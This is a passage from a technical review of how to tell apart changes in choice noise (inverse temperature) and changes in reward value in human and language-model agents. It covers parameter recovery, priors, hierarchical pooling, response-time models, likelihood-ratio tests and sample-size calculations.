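| Standard questionnaire, money now or 7 to 186 days later | 27 | correlations of 0.33 to 0.51 |
| $100 now, or $120 to $500 in 2 to 38 months, in every combination | 380 | correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Choices tailored to each person to bring out three known effects | 300 | poor, with a negative correlation for at least one parameter in the exponential model |

The questionnaire's failure is unsurprising because it had only 27 choices. The tailored design had almost as many choices as the successful one, so its failure needs another explanation. Ballard and colleagues suspect that one-sided answers were the cause. In two of the design's three blocks, most people picked the same option at least 85% of the time. This resembles an experiment with every stake on one side of indifference. The tailoring brought out the effects the original researchers wanted to demonstrate but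 made the choices much less useful for measurement.

More complex models did worse even with 380 choices. Three models with three parameters each had recovery correlations above 0.7 throughout. In a fourth, the hyperboloid model, the correlation for the parameter that bends the discount curve was only 0.45 to 0.47. A model that fits real data well can still be useless for measuring a change in its parameters. The additive utility model described people's choices best in two of the three designs and second best in the other, yet at least one of its parameters had a recovery correlation below 0.1 with 380 choices.

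The tailored experiment also collected choices from real people, and each person answered three blocks of 100. If the parameters were stable traits, estimates from different blocks should have agreed. Across the three pairwise comparisons of blocks, only 5, 9 and 7 of the 37 parameters in the 11 models showed a clear correlation. Ballard and colleagues caution that poor recovery alone could explain this. Either way, an experimenter who used one block before a suspected change and another after it could mistake a change of questions for a change in the person.

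### Language models and other AI agents

A few recovery studies from 2025 and 2026 concern AI agents. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested a model intended for decisions by language models. Each option has uncertain consequences, to which the agent assigns its own probabilities and utilities. A softmax rule with a sensitivity parameter (an inverse temperature) turns expected utilities into choices. Helzner fixes the utility scale by setting the worst consequence to 0 and the best to 1.

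In 50 simulated data sets, the 90% interval for the sensitivity contained the true value 45 times, which is the expected number. The intervals were wider for very consistent agents. Beliefs and utilities were much harder to recover, because a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other. Adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in theory, but it narrowed their intervals by less than 1% when the total number of choices was kept the same.

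This reverses the pattern in Olschewski and colleagues' gambles, where the preference was easier to recover than the noise. Which parameter is harder to recover depends on what each can trade off against in a given design, so noise is not always harder to estimate than preferences.

*BioLLMAgent* (2026), which combines a language model with an internal learning model to simulate human decisions, reports recovery correlations above 0.84 for two decision weights (one for options that win often and one for repeating choices) and above 0.61 for the learning parameters. These correlations are for the internal learning model, so they don't show how well the same parameters could be recovered from a language model choosing by itself. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) includes a recovery study with 300 trials of a four-machine task. It also fitted a softmax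 model to an algorithm that explores at random on a fixed share of trials and otherwise takes the option that looks best. The estimated β fell steadily as that share rose, so β can track noise even in an agent that doesn't follow the softmax rule.

Real language models can choose too consistently, a problem that simulations based on human parameters may miss. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), language models chose between options with equal chances of reward, and their average estimated inverse temperature (β) was between 4.998 and 4.999, effectively the highest value the fit allowed. The estimate had close to zero reliability because the models hardly differed on it, while the learning rate was highly reliable. A recovery check for such an agent has to include very high values of β, and the experiment needs closer choices.

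Exact confounds also occur in studies of language models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares risky choices by language models and by 360 people, using a choice model whose loss-aversion parameter multiplies the value of every loss. When all the outcomes are losses, this parameter multiplies every utility difference, so it cannot be separated from β. The researchers replaced the two parameters with one β for gains and another for losses. The model can then be estimated, but a higher β for losses could mean either that the agent cares more about losses or that it chooses more consistently when facing them.

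In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) jointly estimated preferences and noise from the choices of three language models in three games, with 500 scenarios per game. They fixed the scale by requiring the absolute values of the preference weights to sum to one. To create agents with roughly known preferences, they instructed the models to adopt 24 profiles, such as caring only about their own payoff. The estimates broadly matched the instructions but diverged from them in particular games and models. In a simulation, such a divergence would be an estimation error, but here the language model may not have followed its instructions.

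Noise is easier to control. A language model draws each token (a word or part of one) from a softmax distribution over its raw scores, and the user can often set the distribution's temperature τ. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the scores as utilities multiplied by a constant κ, so β equals κ/τ. If the model answers with a single token, doubling τ should halve the estimated β and leave g unchanged. An experimenter can use this prediction to test a design on the real agent. The test doesn't reveal whether retraining has changed β, because retraining could alter κ.

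The sampling temperature τ is less closely linked to choice noise when a model writes out its reasoning before it chooses, because τ then affects every step. Helzner varied the sampling temperature of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an insurance task and a task with gambles on urns. Temperature had a structured effect on the estimated sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task. The method may still have worked in the other two, since a higher sampling temperature need not make the final decision noisier.

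### From one period to two

The recovery figures above all describe an agent at a single point in time. If the errors in two periods are independent and equally large, the standard error of an estimated change is about 1.4 times that of a single estimate. Taking the ratio of the two estimates removes any bias that multiplies θ by the same factor in both periods, but it doesn't remove random error.

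Olschewski and colleagues' switching set has 180 choices in each period. With standardisation, the average error is 14%, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.18 for log θ and about 0.25 for its change between periods. Halving θ would be a change of 2.8 standard errors, which a test would usually detect. Without standardisation, the average error is 40%, and halving θ would be a change of only about one standard error.

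The figures for α apply less directly to g, because a change in α bends the whole utility curve, whereas g is an amount added to one option. Estimating g still requires choices near indifference and the same questions in both periods.

Recovery correlations overstate how well a design measures change. If r is the correlation between true and estimated values, and the errors in two sessions are independent, the estimates from the two sessions correlate at r² across players who have not changed. This limit on reliability is lower than the limit of r that Danwitz and colleagues give. For β with 100 trials, r is 0.87 and r² is 0.76.

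Changes in β can be harder to recover than β itself, because they usually vary less between people. With 300 trials, the correlation between true and estimated values is 0.94 for β, but about 0.70 for changes in β if the true changes are half as spread out as the players' β values.

Recovery correlations depend on how much the simulated players differ, so two parameters with similar correlations can differ greatly in how easily a change can be detected. In the slot-machine simulations, β had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.08, while ρ had a mean of 5.8 points and a standard deviation of 4.2. At 300 trials, their correlations of 0.94 and 0.92 imply errors of roughly 0.03 for β and 1.8 points for ρ. Halving the average β would therefore change it by about 2.8 times the standard error of a difference between two estimates, compared with about 1.2 times for ρ.

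## Why do the two estimates trade off, and do priors, pooling or response times help?

When the stakes vary little, many pairs of β and g fit the choices almost equally well, and a fit that overestimates β underestimates g. Priors and pooling can make these estimates more stable without making them more accurate. Response times add information, but they don't determine the scale of reward, so the experimenter still needs stakes that vary widely.

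### A ridge in the joint posterior

Suppose all the stakes lie close to some average value M. The choices then determine the log-odds near M quite precisely but reveal little about the slope. Any pair of β and g that gives the right value of

β × (M + g)

fits nearly as well as the best pair. On a plot with β on one axis and g on the other, the joint posterior therefore forms a long, curved ridge. If M is 0, the ridge follows the curve on which β × g is constant.

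A scatter plot of the posterior draws shows the ridge. Broomell, Sloman and He (2026) explain how to read such plots in *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies*. Well-identified parameters give a roughly elliptical cloud with one peak, while unidentifiable ones give a flat ridge or several peaks. A tilted or bent cloud suggests that the parameters depend on each other, but an upright cloud does not rule this out. Plotting log β against log g helps when M is 0 and g is positive, because the curve becomes a straight line.

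A profile likelihood for β also traces the ridge if the analyst records the refitted g along with the log-likelihood. The table gives both for an agent with β = 2 and g = 1 that makes 100 choices at each of two fees and picks A exactly as often as the model predicts. The fees are 0 and 0.5 in the one-sided design whose estimates had a correlation of −0.94, and 0.23 and 1.77 in the D-optimal design.

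| β fixed at | Best g, fees 0 and 0.5 | Loss of log-likelihood | Best g, fees 0.23 and 1.77 | Loss of log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1 | 24 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 3.1 | 1 | 25 |

A 95% interval for β contains the values that lower the log-likelihood by less than 1.92 from its maximum. With the one-sided fees, halving β lowers it by only 0.9, because g rises to 1.7 and makes up for most of the change. With the D-optimal fees, g stays at 1 when β is halved, and the fit gets much worse.

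For the one-sided design, the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 3.6 for β and about 0.7 to 3 for g. Both intervals are correct, but reading them separately is misleading because they seem to allow β = 3.5 together with g = 2.9. An agent with those values would almost never turn down A without a fee, but this agent does so 12% of the time.

Separate intervals can also hide a change. Suppose β falls to 1 while g stays the same, and the experimenter repeats the one-sided design. The early and late intervals overlap widely for both parameters, so an analyst who looks only at them would report no clear change in either. Yet the agent chooses A 68% of the time overall, down from 81%, a difference that chance would produce about three times in 1,000. The analyst should instead plot the change in log β against the change in g. The plot would show a ridge that misses the point where both changes are zero,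 so at least one parameter has changed, but the analyst cannot tell from the choices whether it was β, g or both.

More trials at the same stakes reduce both standard errors but do not change the correlation. Every entry of the information matrix grows in proportion to the number of choices, so the variances and the covariance all shrink by the same factor. Going from 200 to 20,000 choices at the one-sided fees cuts the standard errors to a tenth, to 0.038 for log β and 0.027 for g, but leaves the correlation at −0.94. If the analyst already knew g, 200 choices would give log β a standard error of 0.13. Estimating g as well triples that standard error, regardless of the number of trials.

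Changing the stakes does remove the correlation. Broomell and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which

y = b₁ × x₁ + b₁ × b₂ × x₂ + noise.

If x₁ is the added stake m and x₂ is always 1, the right-hand side is β × (m + g) plus noise. The model is unidentifiable when x₁ does not vary. Wider variation in x₁ gives more information about b₁ and, through b₁, about b₂.

The stakes also affect the direction of the trade-off. Broomell and colleagues examined a category-learning model with one parameter for attention and another for sensitivity to differences. The two estimates were strongly associated in two conditions of the same experiment, but with opposite signs. In the added-stake design, the association changes sign when the experimenter moves all the stakes from one side of indifference to the other. An experimenter who does this between the two periods could mistake a change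 in the direction of the errors for a change in the agent.

### Value functions and error models

Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, trace the trade-off to a structure that many models share, in which a subjective value function is combined with a probabilistic choice rule. The value function turns payments or other features into values, and the choice rule turns differences between values into probabilities. If a parameter of the value function stretches all the differences, a lower inverse temperature can largely undo the effect. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found the trade-off in well-known models of risky choice, categorisation and memory.

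In simulations with a generic choice model, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that strong correlations between parameters made estimates less accurate and made it especially hard to detect differences between groups or links between a parameter and an outside variable. Detecting a change between two periods is a similar task.

The errors can also be systematic. Broomell and colleagues simulated lottery choices by agents with power utility x^α, the same function as in Olschewski and colleagues' gambles. With a true α of 0.3, the average estimate of α was 0.30 when the inverse temperature was 1, but 0.59 when it was 0.2. An agent that only became noisier would therefore appear, on average, to have become much more willing to take risks. Their linear regression had no such bias, even though its estimates were correlated.

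Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues propose changing how the model represents error, for example by using a constant error term, which makes the agent pick the worse option equally often however large the difference in value. Stretching the values then has no effect on the errors, so the two parameters no longer compensate for each other. In the added-stake design, g would be the fee at which the agent switches from mostly A to mostly B, and the error rate would be the share of choices on the wrong side of that switch. The drawback is that error frequency no longer shows how large a reward difference is. The model would also fit badly if the agent errs more often when the options are close in value.

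Another option is parameter stochasticity, in which the preference itself varies from one choice to the next and the agent always picks what it prefers at that moment. This can help in models with curved value functions, but it makes no difference to the added-stake design. Suppose the agent's reward for A on each trial is g + u/β, where u is random noise with a standard logistic distribution. The agent picks A whenever m + g + u/β is above zero, which happens with probability

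1 / (1 + exp(−β × (m + g))).

An agent with a steady preference and noisy choices is indistinguishable from one with a fluctuating preference and no other noise, because both choose according to the Boltzmann rule.

*Noisy Parameters in Risky Choice* shows that in models with more complicated value functions, noise in a parameter can systematically distort choice probabilities even when it is symmetric and averages zero. Two people with the same average parameter values may then choose differently because their parameters fluctuate by different amounts. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues also found that changing the error model could change the conclusions drawn from two real datasets of risky choices. An analyst should therefore choose the error model before looking at the results and check whether another one would give a different answer.

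### Priors

A Bayesian analyst can always get an estimate from a ridge, because the prior favours some points on it over others. Suppose the experimenter offers A only at m = 0, collects unlimited choices, and sees the log-odds fall from 2 to 1. The analyst gives log β and log g independent normal priors centred on β = 2 and g = 1 in both periods. The choices determine only the sum of log β and log g, which has fallen by 0.69. The posterior mean divides this fall between the two parameters in proportion to their prior variances.

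| Prior standard deviation of log β | Prior standard deviation of log g | Later β | Later g | Posterior standard deviation of each logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The first analyst reports that A lost half its reward, and the second reports that the agent became noisier. Both report small uncertainties, and each would get the same result again if they repeated the experiment. They analyzed identical choices, so their disagreement comes entirely from the priors. Posterior contraction does not reveal the problem either. Nearly all of the precision behind the first row's contraction of 0.96 for log g comes from the assumption that β hardly changes, so the high value is not strong evidence about the reward.

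A narrow prior on β is reasonable if there is independent evidence for it, such as earlier calibrations of the same agent. Otherwise the analyst should repeat the fit with the prior variances swapped. If the diagnosis changes, the choice data were not enough to identify the cause.

Some researchers fit the model to one group of people and use the distribution of the estimates as a prior for the next group, a method Gershman proposed in 2016. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, tested whether these empirical priors improve recovery. ("Sloppy" models are identifiable, but a change in one parameter can largely compensate for a change in another.) They point out that separate priors limit how far each parameter can vary but not how the parameters vary together, as they do in a trade-off. The earlier estimates may also be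 unreliable.

Their first simulations used a two-option learning task with 100 trials. Recovery was generally poor, and the empirical priors did not consistently improve it. Changing the experiment helped more. In the simplest model, doubling the number of trials raised the squared correlation between true and estimated inverse temperatures from 0.52 to 0.62. Also showing the simulated players what the unchosen option would have paid raised it from 0.52 to 0.64 without adding trials.

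Even with 2,000 trials, the 95% interval for β covered a third of its allowed range on average. This is partly because the range ran from 0 to 50 while the rewards were only 0 or 1, so many simulated agents chose too consistently to tell apart.

Spektor and Kellen then tried a fully Bayesian version that also captured the correlations between parameters. The simulated people accepted or rejected 64 gambles, each with an even chance of a gain or a loss. The model had parameters for outcome sensitivity, loss aversion, and choice sensitivity (an inverse temperature). The table shows the results for choice sensitivity when the true values came from a prior based on 191 real people.

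| Prior used in the fit | Width of the 95% interval, as a share of the allowed range | Intervals that contained the true value | Squared correlation with the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 78% | 85% | 0.06 |
| The prior that generated the true values | 50% | 57% | 0.07 |
| A prior from a different version of the task | 45% | 46% | 0.02 |

The correct prior made the intervals much narrower, but the estimates were still almost useless for telling consistent agents from noisy ones. The narrower intervals also missed the true value more often.

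By the logic of simulation-based calibration, correct 95% intervals must contain true values drawn from the analyst's own prior 95% of the time, however weak the data. The observed rate of 57% therefore suggests a fault in the computation, not just uninformative choices. Such a fault might also have affected the correlations, but values near zero would be expected when 64 choices have to determine parameters that compensate for each other. Spektor and Kellen conclude that researchers should put more effort into making their experiments informative, because statistical methods cannot make up for a poor design.

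### Pooling across people

A hierarchical model assumes that each person's parameters come from a group distribution, and it estimates that distribution together with the individual values. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, describe this as partial pooling, a compromise between treating everyone as identical and treating everyone separately. Partial pooling pulls unusual estimates towards the group average, an effect called shrinkage.

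In the simplest case, where a single parameter has normally distributed errors, the pooled estimate is

group mean + t² / (t² + e²) × (separate estimate − group mean),

where t is the standard deviation of the parameter across people and e is the standard error of one person's estimate. If the design is informative and each person makes only a few choices, shrinkage removes noise and makes the estimates more accurate on average.

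Pooling also shrinks real changes. Suppose log β has a standard deviation of 0.3 across people, and the analyst pulls everyone's estimates in both periods towards the same group mean. With 200 choices per period at the one-sided fees, e is 0.38 and the shrinkage factor is 0.38. If one person's β halves, the pooled estimates show a fall of only 23% on average. At the D-optimal fees, e is 0.12, the factor is 0.86, and the estimated fall is 45%. Pooling therefore distorts a change most when the design is poor, because the trade-off between β and g then makes e large.

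Scheibehenne and Pachur found a related effect in real data. In two sessions a week apart, 64 people each made 138 choices between lotteries. The researchers fitted two models of risky choice. In both, choice sensitivity and sensitivity to outcomes had a strong negative correlation in the posterior (−0.92 and −0.82). Pooled and separate estimates also differed most for these parameters.

In one of the models, the correlation between people's choice sensitivity in the two sessions was 0.74 when the researchers fitted each person separately and 0.29 when they pooled. The higher figure depends partly on a few people with very high values in both sessions, whom pooling pulled towards everyone else. Pooled estimates had smaller absolute differences between sessions and predicted individual choices about as well as the separate estimates. But if the differences are smaller because of shrinkage,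 they don't help an analyst tell whether one person has changed.

Pooling also can't show whether people differ in noise or in how much they care. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose consider models in which each person has a scale, equivalent to β, and a set of taste coefficients, such as the importance of time and money. The choice probabilities depend only on the scale multiplied by each coefficient. If only the scale varies between people, all the products rise and fall together. But correlated tastes can produce the same pattern, since some people may care more about everything. For any distribution of scales and tastes, a distribution of tastes alone can produce the same products.

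Some earlier researchers believed they had separated the two because adding a random scale made their models fit better. Hess and Rose repeated the exercise with 17,020 choices between travel routes by 2,197 people in Denmark. When they gave the coefficients normal distributions and allowed them to be correlated, adding a random scale improved the log-likelihood by 307. This large improvement does not establish that scale varies, because multiplying a normal variable by a random scale also changes the shape of its distribution, and a more flexible shape can fit better whatever the cause.

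They then used lognormal distributions, which keep the same shape when multiplied together, so the extra flexibility disappeared.

| Taste coefficients | Random scale | Log-likelihood | Estimated standard deviation of log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | No | −9,326.7 | – |
| Uncorrelated | Yes | −9,326.5 | 1.86 |
| Correlated | Yes | −9,323.9 | 0.12 |

The three models are formally equivalent, and Hess and Rose attribute the small differences in fit to simulation error. Yet one model implies that people differ greatly in scale, and another implies that they hardly differ.

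The argument doesn't apply when the analyst ties scale to something measured, such as a characteristic of the person or the conditions of the choice. For example, an experimenter could impose time pressure on a random half of the trials. If all the log-odds shrink by the same factor on those trials, the analyst can attribute the change to scale, provided time pressure doesn't also make people care less about everything. "Before" and "after" are measured conditions too, but tastes may have changed between them, so the analyst still needs an anchor or a known stake whose value has stayed the same.

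Hess and Rose mention two other exceptions. The analyst can link scale to measurements other than the choices, or use a model in which utility is not proportional to the coefficients. They warn that in both cases the estimated scale may still partly reflect something else.

### Response times

Response times are one kind of additional measurement. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up with random noise until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the boundary it reaches determines the choice. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution. The average speed of the evidence, or drift, is b × (m + g), where b converts reward into evidence. If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a variance of 1,

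log-odds of A = a × b × (m + g),

so β equals a × b. The average decision time is

a / (2 × drift) × tanh(a × drift / 2).

Choices alone identify only the product of caution and drift, but response times can separate the two. The table applies this to the running example at m = 0.

| State of the agent | a | b | g | Chooses A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
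| Later: less cautious | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
| Later: reward produces weaker evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| Later: A worth half as much | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |

Response times identify the agent that has become hasty, but they cannot separate the last two agents. At a single stake, the drift depends only on b × g, so both agents have the same distribution of response times. The experimenter still has to vary m to separate them.

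Once m varies, response times make the estimates more precise, especially at easy stakes. If a is 2 and the drift rises from 2 to 4, the error rate falls from 1.8% to 0.03%, a difference that would take hundreds of choices to detect. The average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25 seconds, which is much easier to detect.

Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, measured how much response times improve precision in a task common in studies of human learning. Each first choice usually leads to one pair of options but sometimes to another, and a second choice from that pair may earn a reward. The weighting parameter w describes how far people plan ahead instead of repeating first choices that led to a reward. The researchers simulated choices from a softmax model, and choices with response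 times from a drift-diffusion model, then refitted each model to its own data. The table gives the correlations between true and recovered values with 200 trials.

| Parameter | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting parameter w | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Inverse temperature β, first choice | 0.82 | – |
| Inverse temperature β, second choice | 0.89 | – |
| Scaling parameter b, first choice | – | 0.93 |
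| Scaling parameter b, second choice | – | 0.99 |

Without response times, w needed about 1,000 trials to reach 0.82. The figures for β and b are not directly comparable, because b is only one of β's two components. The other, the boundary distance a, had correlations of 0.93 and 0.97, so the simulations recovered both components well.

The improvement was much less clear in real people. Shahar and colleagues had data from 554 people aged 14 to 24 who were tested twice, about a year and a half apart on average. When they fitted each person separately, the correlation between the two estimates of w was 0.16 with choices only and 0.20 with response times as well. With group priors, it was 0.21 with choices only and 0.14 with response times as well. People may have changed between tests, or the drift-diffusion model may describe simulated decisions better than real ones. Shahar and colleagues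 also caution that group priors may make a measure more stable but less valid.

Accuracy and average response time are not enough to fit such a model. Lerche and Voss show that quite different sets of parameters can produce the same two averages. The model has three unknowns: caution, drift, and the time taken to see the options and press a key. The shape of the response-time distribution provides the missing information. Caution and drift can still trade off, and *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models* examines how the error rate affects this problem.

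Response times help only if they reflect how hard the decision is. That is plausible when a person makes one quick decision without interruption, and much less so when people take breaks or look up information. A language model that answers with a single token does the same amount of computation for easy and hard choices, so its delay mostly reflects the hardware and the number of other users. If it reasons in writing first, the length of the reasoning may depend on difficulty, but not necessarily in the way a drift-diffusion model predicts. For any agent, the experimenter can check whether responses are slowest near the indifference point. If they aren't, the analysis should use the choices alone.

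## How many choices are needed to detect a change and name its cause?

With well-placed stakes, about 100 choices before a suspected change and 100 after it are enough to detect a halving of β, or a loss of reward that lowers the log-odds by 1. Naming the cause can take several hundred choices per period, and sometimes more than a thousand, because the experimenter must also show that the other quantity stayed about the same.

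### Four models of what changed

The possible diagnoses correspond to four models of the same choices.

| Model | β in the two periods | g in the two periods | Parameters to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | same | same | 2 |
| Temperature only | different | same | 3 |
| Reward only | same | different | 3 |
| Both | different | different | 4 |

The other three models are nested in the "both" model, because each forces one or two of its parameters to be equal across periods. A nested model can never fit better than the larger one, so the analyst tests whether it fits worse by more than chance would explain. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two maximised log-likelihoods. If the smaller model is true, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each equality imposed. At the 5% level, the analyst rejects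 the smaller model if the statistic exceeds 3.84 for one equality or 5.99 for two.

Suppose the agent in the running example makes 100 choices at each of two fees, 0.23 and 1.77, in each period. At the start, it picks A 82 times at the low fee and 18 times at the high one. The table compares each smaller model with the "both" model for three later agents whose choices match their true probabilities.

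| Later state | A at low fee, high fee | Temperature only | Reward only | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β halved | 68, 32 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| g halved | 63, 7 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| β fell to 0.5, g doubled | 71, 53 | 10.9 | 24.0 | 31.0 |

For the first agent, the analyst rejects "reward only" and "no change" but not "temperature only". For the last agent, the analyst rejects all three smaller models, so both temperature and reward must have changed.

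The temperature-only and reward-only models are not nested in each other, so the analyst tests each against the "both" model. If "no change" is rejected but neither of these two models is, the analyst can conclude that something changed, but not whether it was temperature, reward or both. With a single stake, neither model is ever rejected, because every model that allows a change fits perfectly.

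*Assessing the practical differences between model selection methods* (Evans, 2019) compares nine ways of choosing between models with the same four-way structure, applied to human response times. The two candidate causes were the speed at which evidence builds up and the person's caution. Two of the methods, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), penalize each extra parameter, which is equivalent to changing the threshold of the likelihood-ratio test. The threshold for adding one parameter is 2 under AIC and the logarithm of the number of observations under BIC, which is about 6 for 400 choices. When nothing has changed, each one-parameter comparison therefore finds a false change about 16% of the time with AIC and about 1.4% of the time with BIC.

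### Testing tastes before scale

Marketing researchers faced this problem when they compared choice models fitted to different data sets. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, proposed a way to use standard software to test separately for differences in preferences and in error variance.

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, set out the procedure in two steps:

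1. Test whether tastes are equal while scale may differ. The analyst multiplies every explanatory variable in the second data set by a trial value, fits one model to the combined data, and repeats this to find the value with the highest likelihood. A likelihood-ratio test compares the result with two separate models.
2. If the data do not reject equal tastes, test whether scale is equal too, by comparing the model from step 1 with one in which the multiplier is fixed at 1.

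In the added-stake design, the explanatory variables are m and a constant. Step 1 compares "temperature only" with "both", and step 2 compares "no change" with "temperature only". For the agent whose β halved, the best multiplier is 0.50 and the statistic is 0.0 in step 1 and 10.6 in step 2, so the procedure correctly diagnoses a change in temperature only.

If step 1 rejects equal tastes, the procedure stops. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* compared preferences in South Africa and Zimbabwe and rejected equal tastes (test statistic 44.47), so the researchers could not test for a difference in scale. The added-stake design assumes that a unit of m is worth the same in both periods, so the analyst can still test "reward only" against "both".

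A pass in step 1 is weak evidence of equal tastes if one data set is very noisy. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, showed this with a survey of 318 people about compensating for damage to marine wildlife. They separated out 68 people who seemed to have answered at random. The test did not reject equal tastes between these people and the other 250 (p = 0.08), but the fitted multiplier was about 0.00000002. Any set of preferences multiplied by almost zero looks like random choice, so the result does not show what the 68 people wanted.

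Davis and colleagues' simulated example is closer to a realistic diagnosis. One group of 5,000 cared about four attributes, while another group of 5,000 ignored two of them and chose more noisily. The test statistic for a difference in tastes was only 0.02, with three degrees of freedom. They recommend reporting the scale factor and rescaled preferences for every group so readers can see when a group's preferences are too uncertain to interpret.

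An agent that has become very noisy poses the same problem. If β falls from 2 to 0.2 and the fees stay at 0.23 and 1.77, detecting that A has also lost half its reward would take about 3,200 choices per period. With a few hundred, the result of step 1 would usually be "temperature only", whether or not the reward had changed.

### The coefficient that must stay equal

*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) brought the problem to sociologists. Its example was the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists to associate professor. In separate logistic regressions, each extra published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, and the difference was significant in a standard test. However, every other coefficient was also closer to zero for women. If unmeasured influences mattered more for women's careers, they would have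 shrunk all of the women's coefficients together.

Allison's solution is to assume that at least one underlying coefficient is the same in both groups. That coefficient then plays the same part as an unchanged pair of anchors. He fitted a series of models to the promotion data:

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Equal coefficients, equal noise | −838.53 |
| Equal coefficients, different noise | −836.28 |
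| As above, but the effect of articles may differ | −835.13 |
| Separate models for men and women | −832.73 |

Allowing noise to differ between men and women improved the fit significantly (a statistic of 4.50 with one degree of freedom). After that, the fit was not significantly improved by using separate models (7.10 with four degrees of freedom, p = 0.13) or by letting the effect of articles differ (2.30 with one). The apparent advantage for men could therefore be a difference in noise. Allison warns against drawing conclusions about promotion itself from these simplified models.

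The coefficient assumed equal is the worth of one unit of m in the added-stake design and the reward difference between two unchanged options in an anchor design. Allison acknowledges that if all the true coefficients differ by the same factor, anyone using his tests will attribute the difference to noise, regardless of sample size. The same error occurs in a study of one agent if everything loses value by the same factor.

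An analyst cannot reliably tell from the data which coefficient to hold equal, and choosing the one that changed least can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compared Scotland and Sweden, picked an attribute whose coefficients did not differ significantly in a model that ignored scale. Suppose an agent's β halves while A's reward doubles and B's stays the same. A's raw coefficient, β × g, does not change, so this method would select A as the anchor. The analyst would then report that β was constant and B had lost half its reward. The experimenter should choose the anchor before looking at the choices, for reasons that do not depend on them.

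Later researchers have disagreed about how widely to apply Allison's method. Williams (2009) argues that it can have serious problems and that researchers should not use it routinely. In *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, he places it in a larger class of models in which noise can depend on several measured variables. Kuha and Mills question the common belief that such group comparisons are a problem. Whether they are depends partly on the aim. Allison accepts that comparing the raw coefficients may be fine for describing how outcomes differ, but diagnosing why an agent's choices changed requires more than a description of the change.

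### A formula for the number of choices

Let δ be the true change in log β or in g, and let V₀ and V₁ be the variances that one choice would give before and after it, calculated from the Fisher information. With N choices in each period, the estimated change has a standard error of

√((V₀ + V₁) / N).

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate varies around δ, and it exceeds that threshold 80% of the time if δ is another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true change must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for N gives

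N = 7.85 × (V₀ + V₁) / δ².

*General measures of effect size to calculate power and sample size* (Cochran, Yuan and Rathouz, 2025) describes the general theory for models of this family. Power depends on the non-centrality parameter, which here equals N × δ² / (V₀ + V₁). For one parameter, 80% power requires a value of 7.85. A joint test of "no change" against "both" has two degrees of freedom and requires 9.63. Cochran and colleagues note that exact calculations often require details that researchers don't have when planning, such as the full distribution of the explanatory variables. An experimenter who sets the stakes knows that distribution and only has to guess β and g.

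Suppose the experimenter expects β to double and uses the stakes that are best for the early β, which give log-odds of ±2.40. Three versions of the calculation give different answers.

| Calculation | V₀ | V₁ | Choices per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early variance used for both periods | 2.28 | 2.28 | 75 |
| True later variance | 2.28 | 5.36 | 125 |
| Stakes centred between the two states | 2.65 | 2.76 | 89 |

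The later variance is larger because doubling β moves the log-odds to ±4.80, where the agent rarely errs. Centring the stakes, so that the log-odds are ±1.70 before the change and ±3.39 after it, reduces the number of choices needed to 89. If β halves instead, stakes that give ±2.40 before the change require 101 choices, and centred stakes again require 89. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026), on clinical validation studies, also uses variances calculated assuming the effect is real.

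Even the figure of 125 is approximate. After β has doubled, an agent facing stakes at ±4.80 has a 36% chance of making no errors in 125 choices. If it makes none, the estimate of β is infinite and its standard error is meaningless. The likelihood-ratio statistic stays finite, so its power can be calculated by listing every possible number of errors. If the experimenter knows the indifference point, the test has 75% power with 75 choices per period and 91% with 125. The number needed for 80% power lies between the two results of the formula.

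Small changes take many more choices to detect, because N grows with 1/δ². A 25% rise in β changes log β by 0.22 and needs about 720 choices per period by the simple formula. A 25% fall changes log β by more, 0.29, so it needs about 430.

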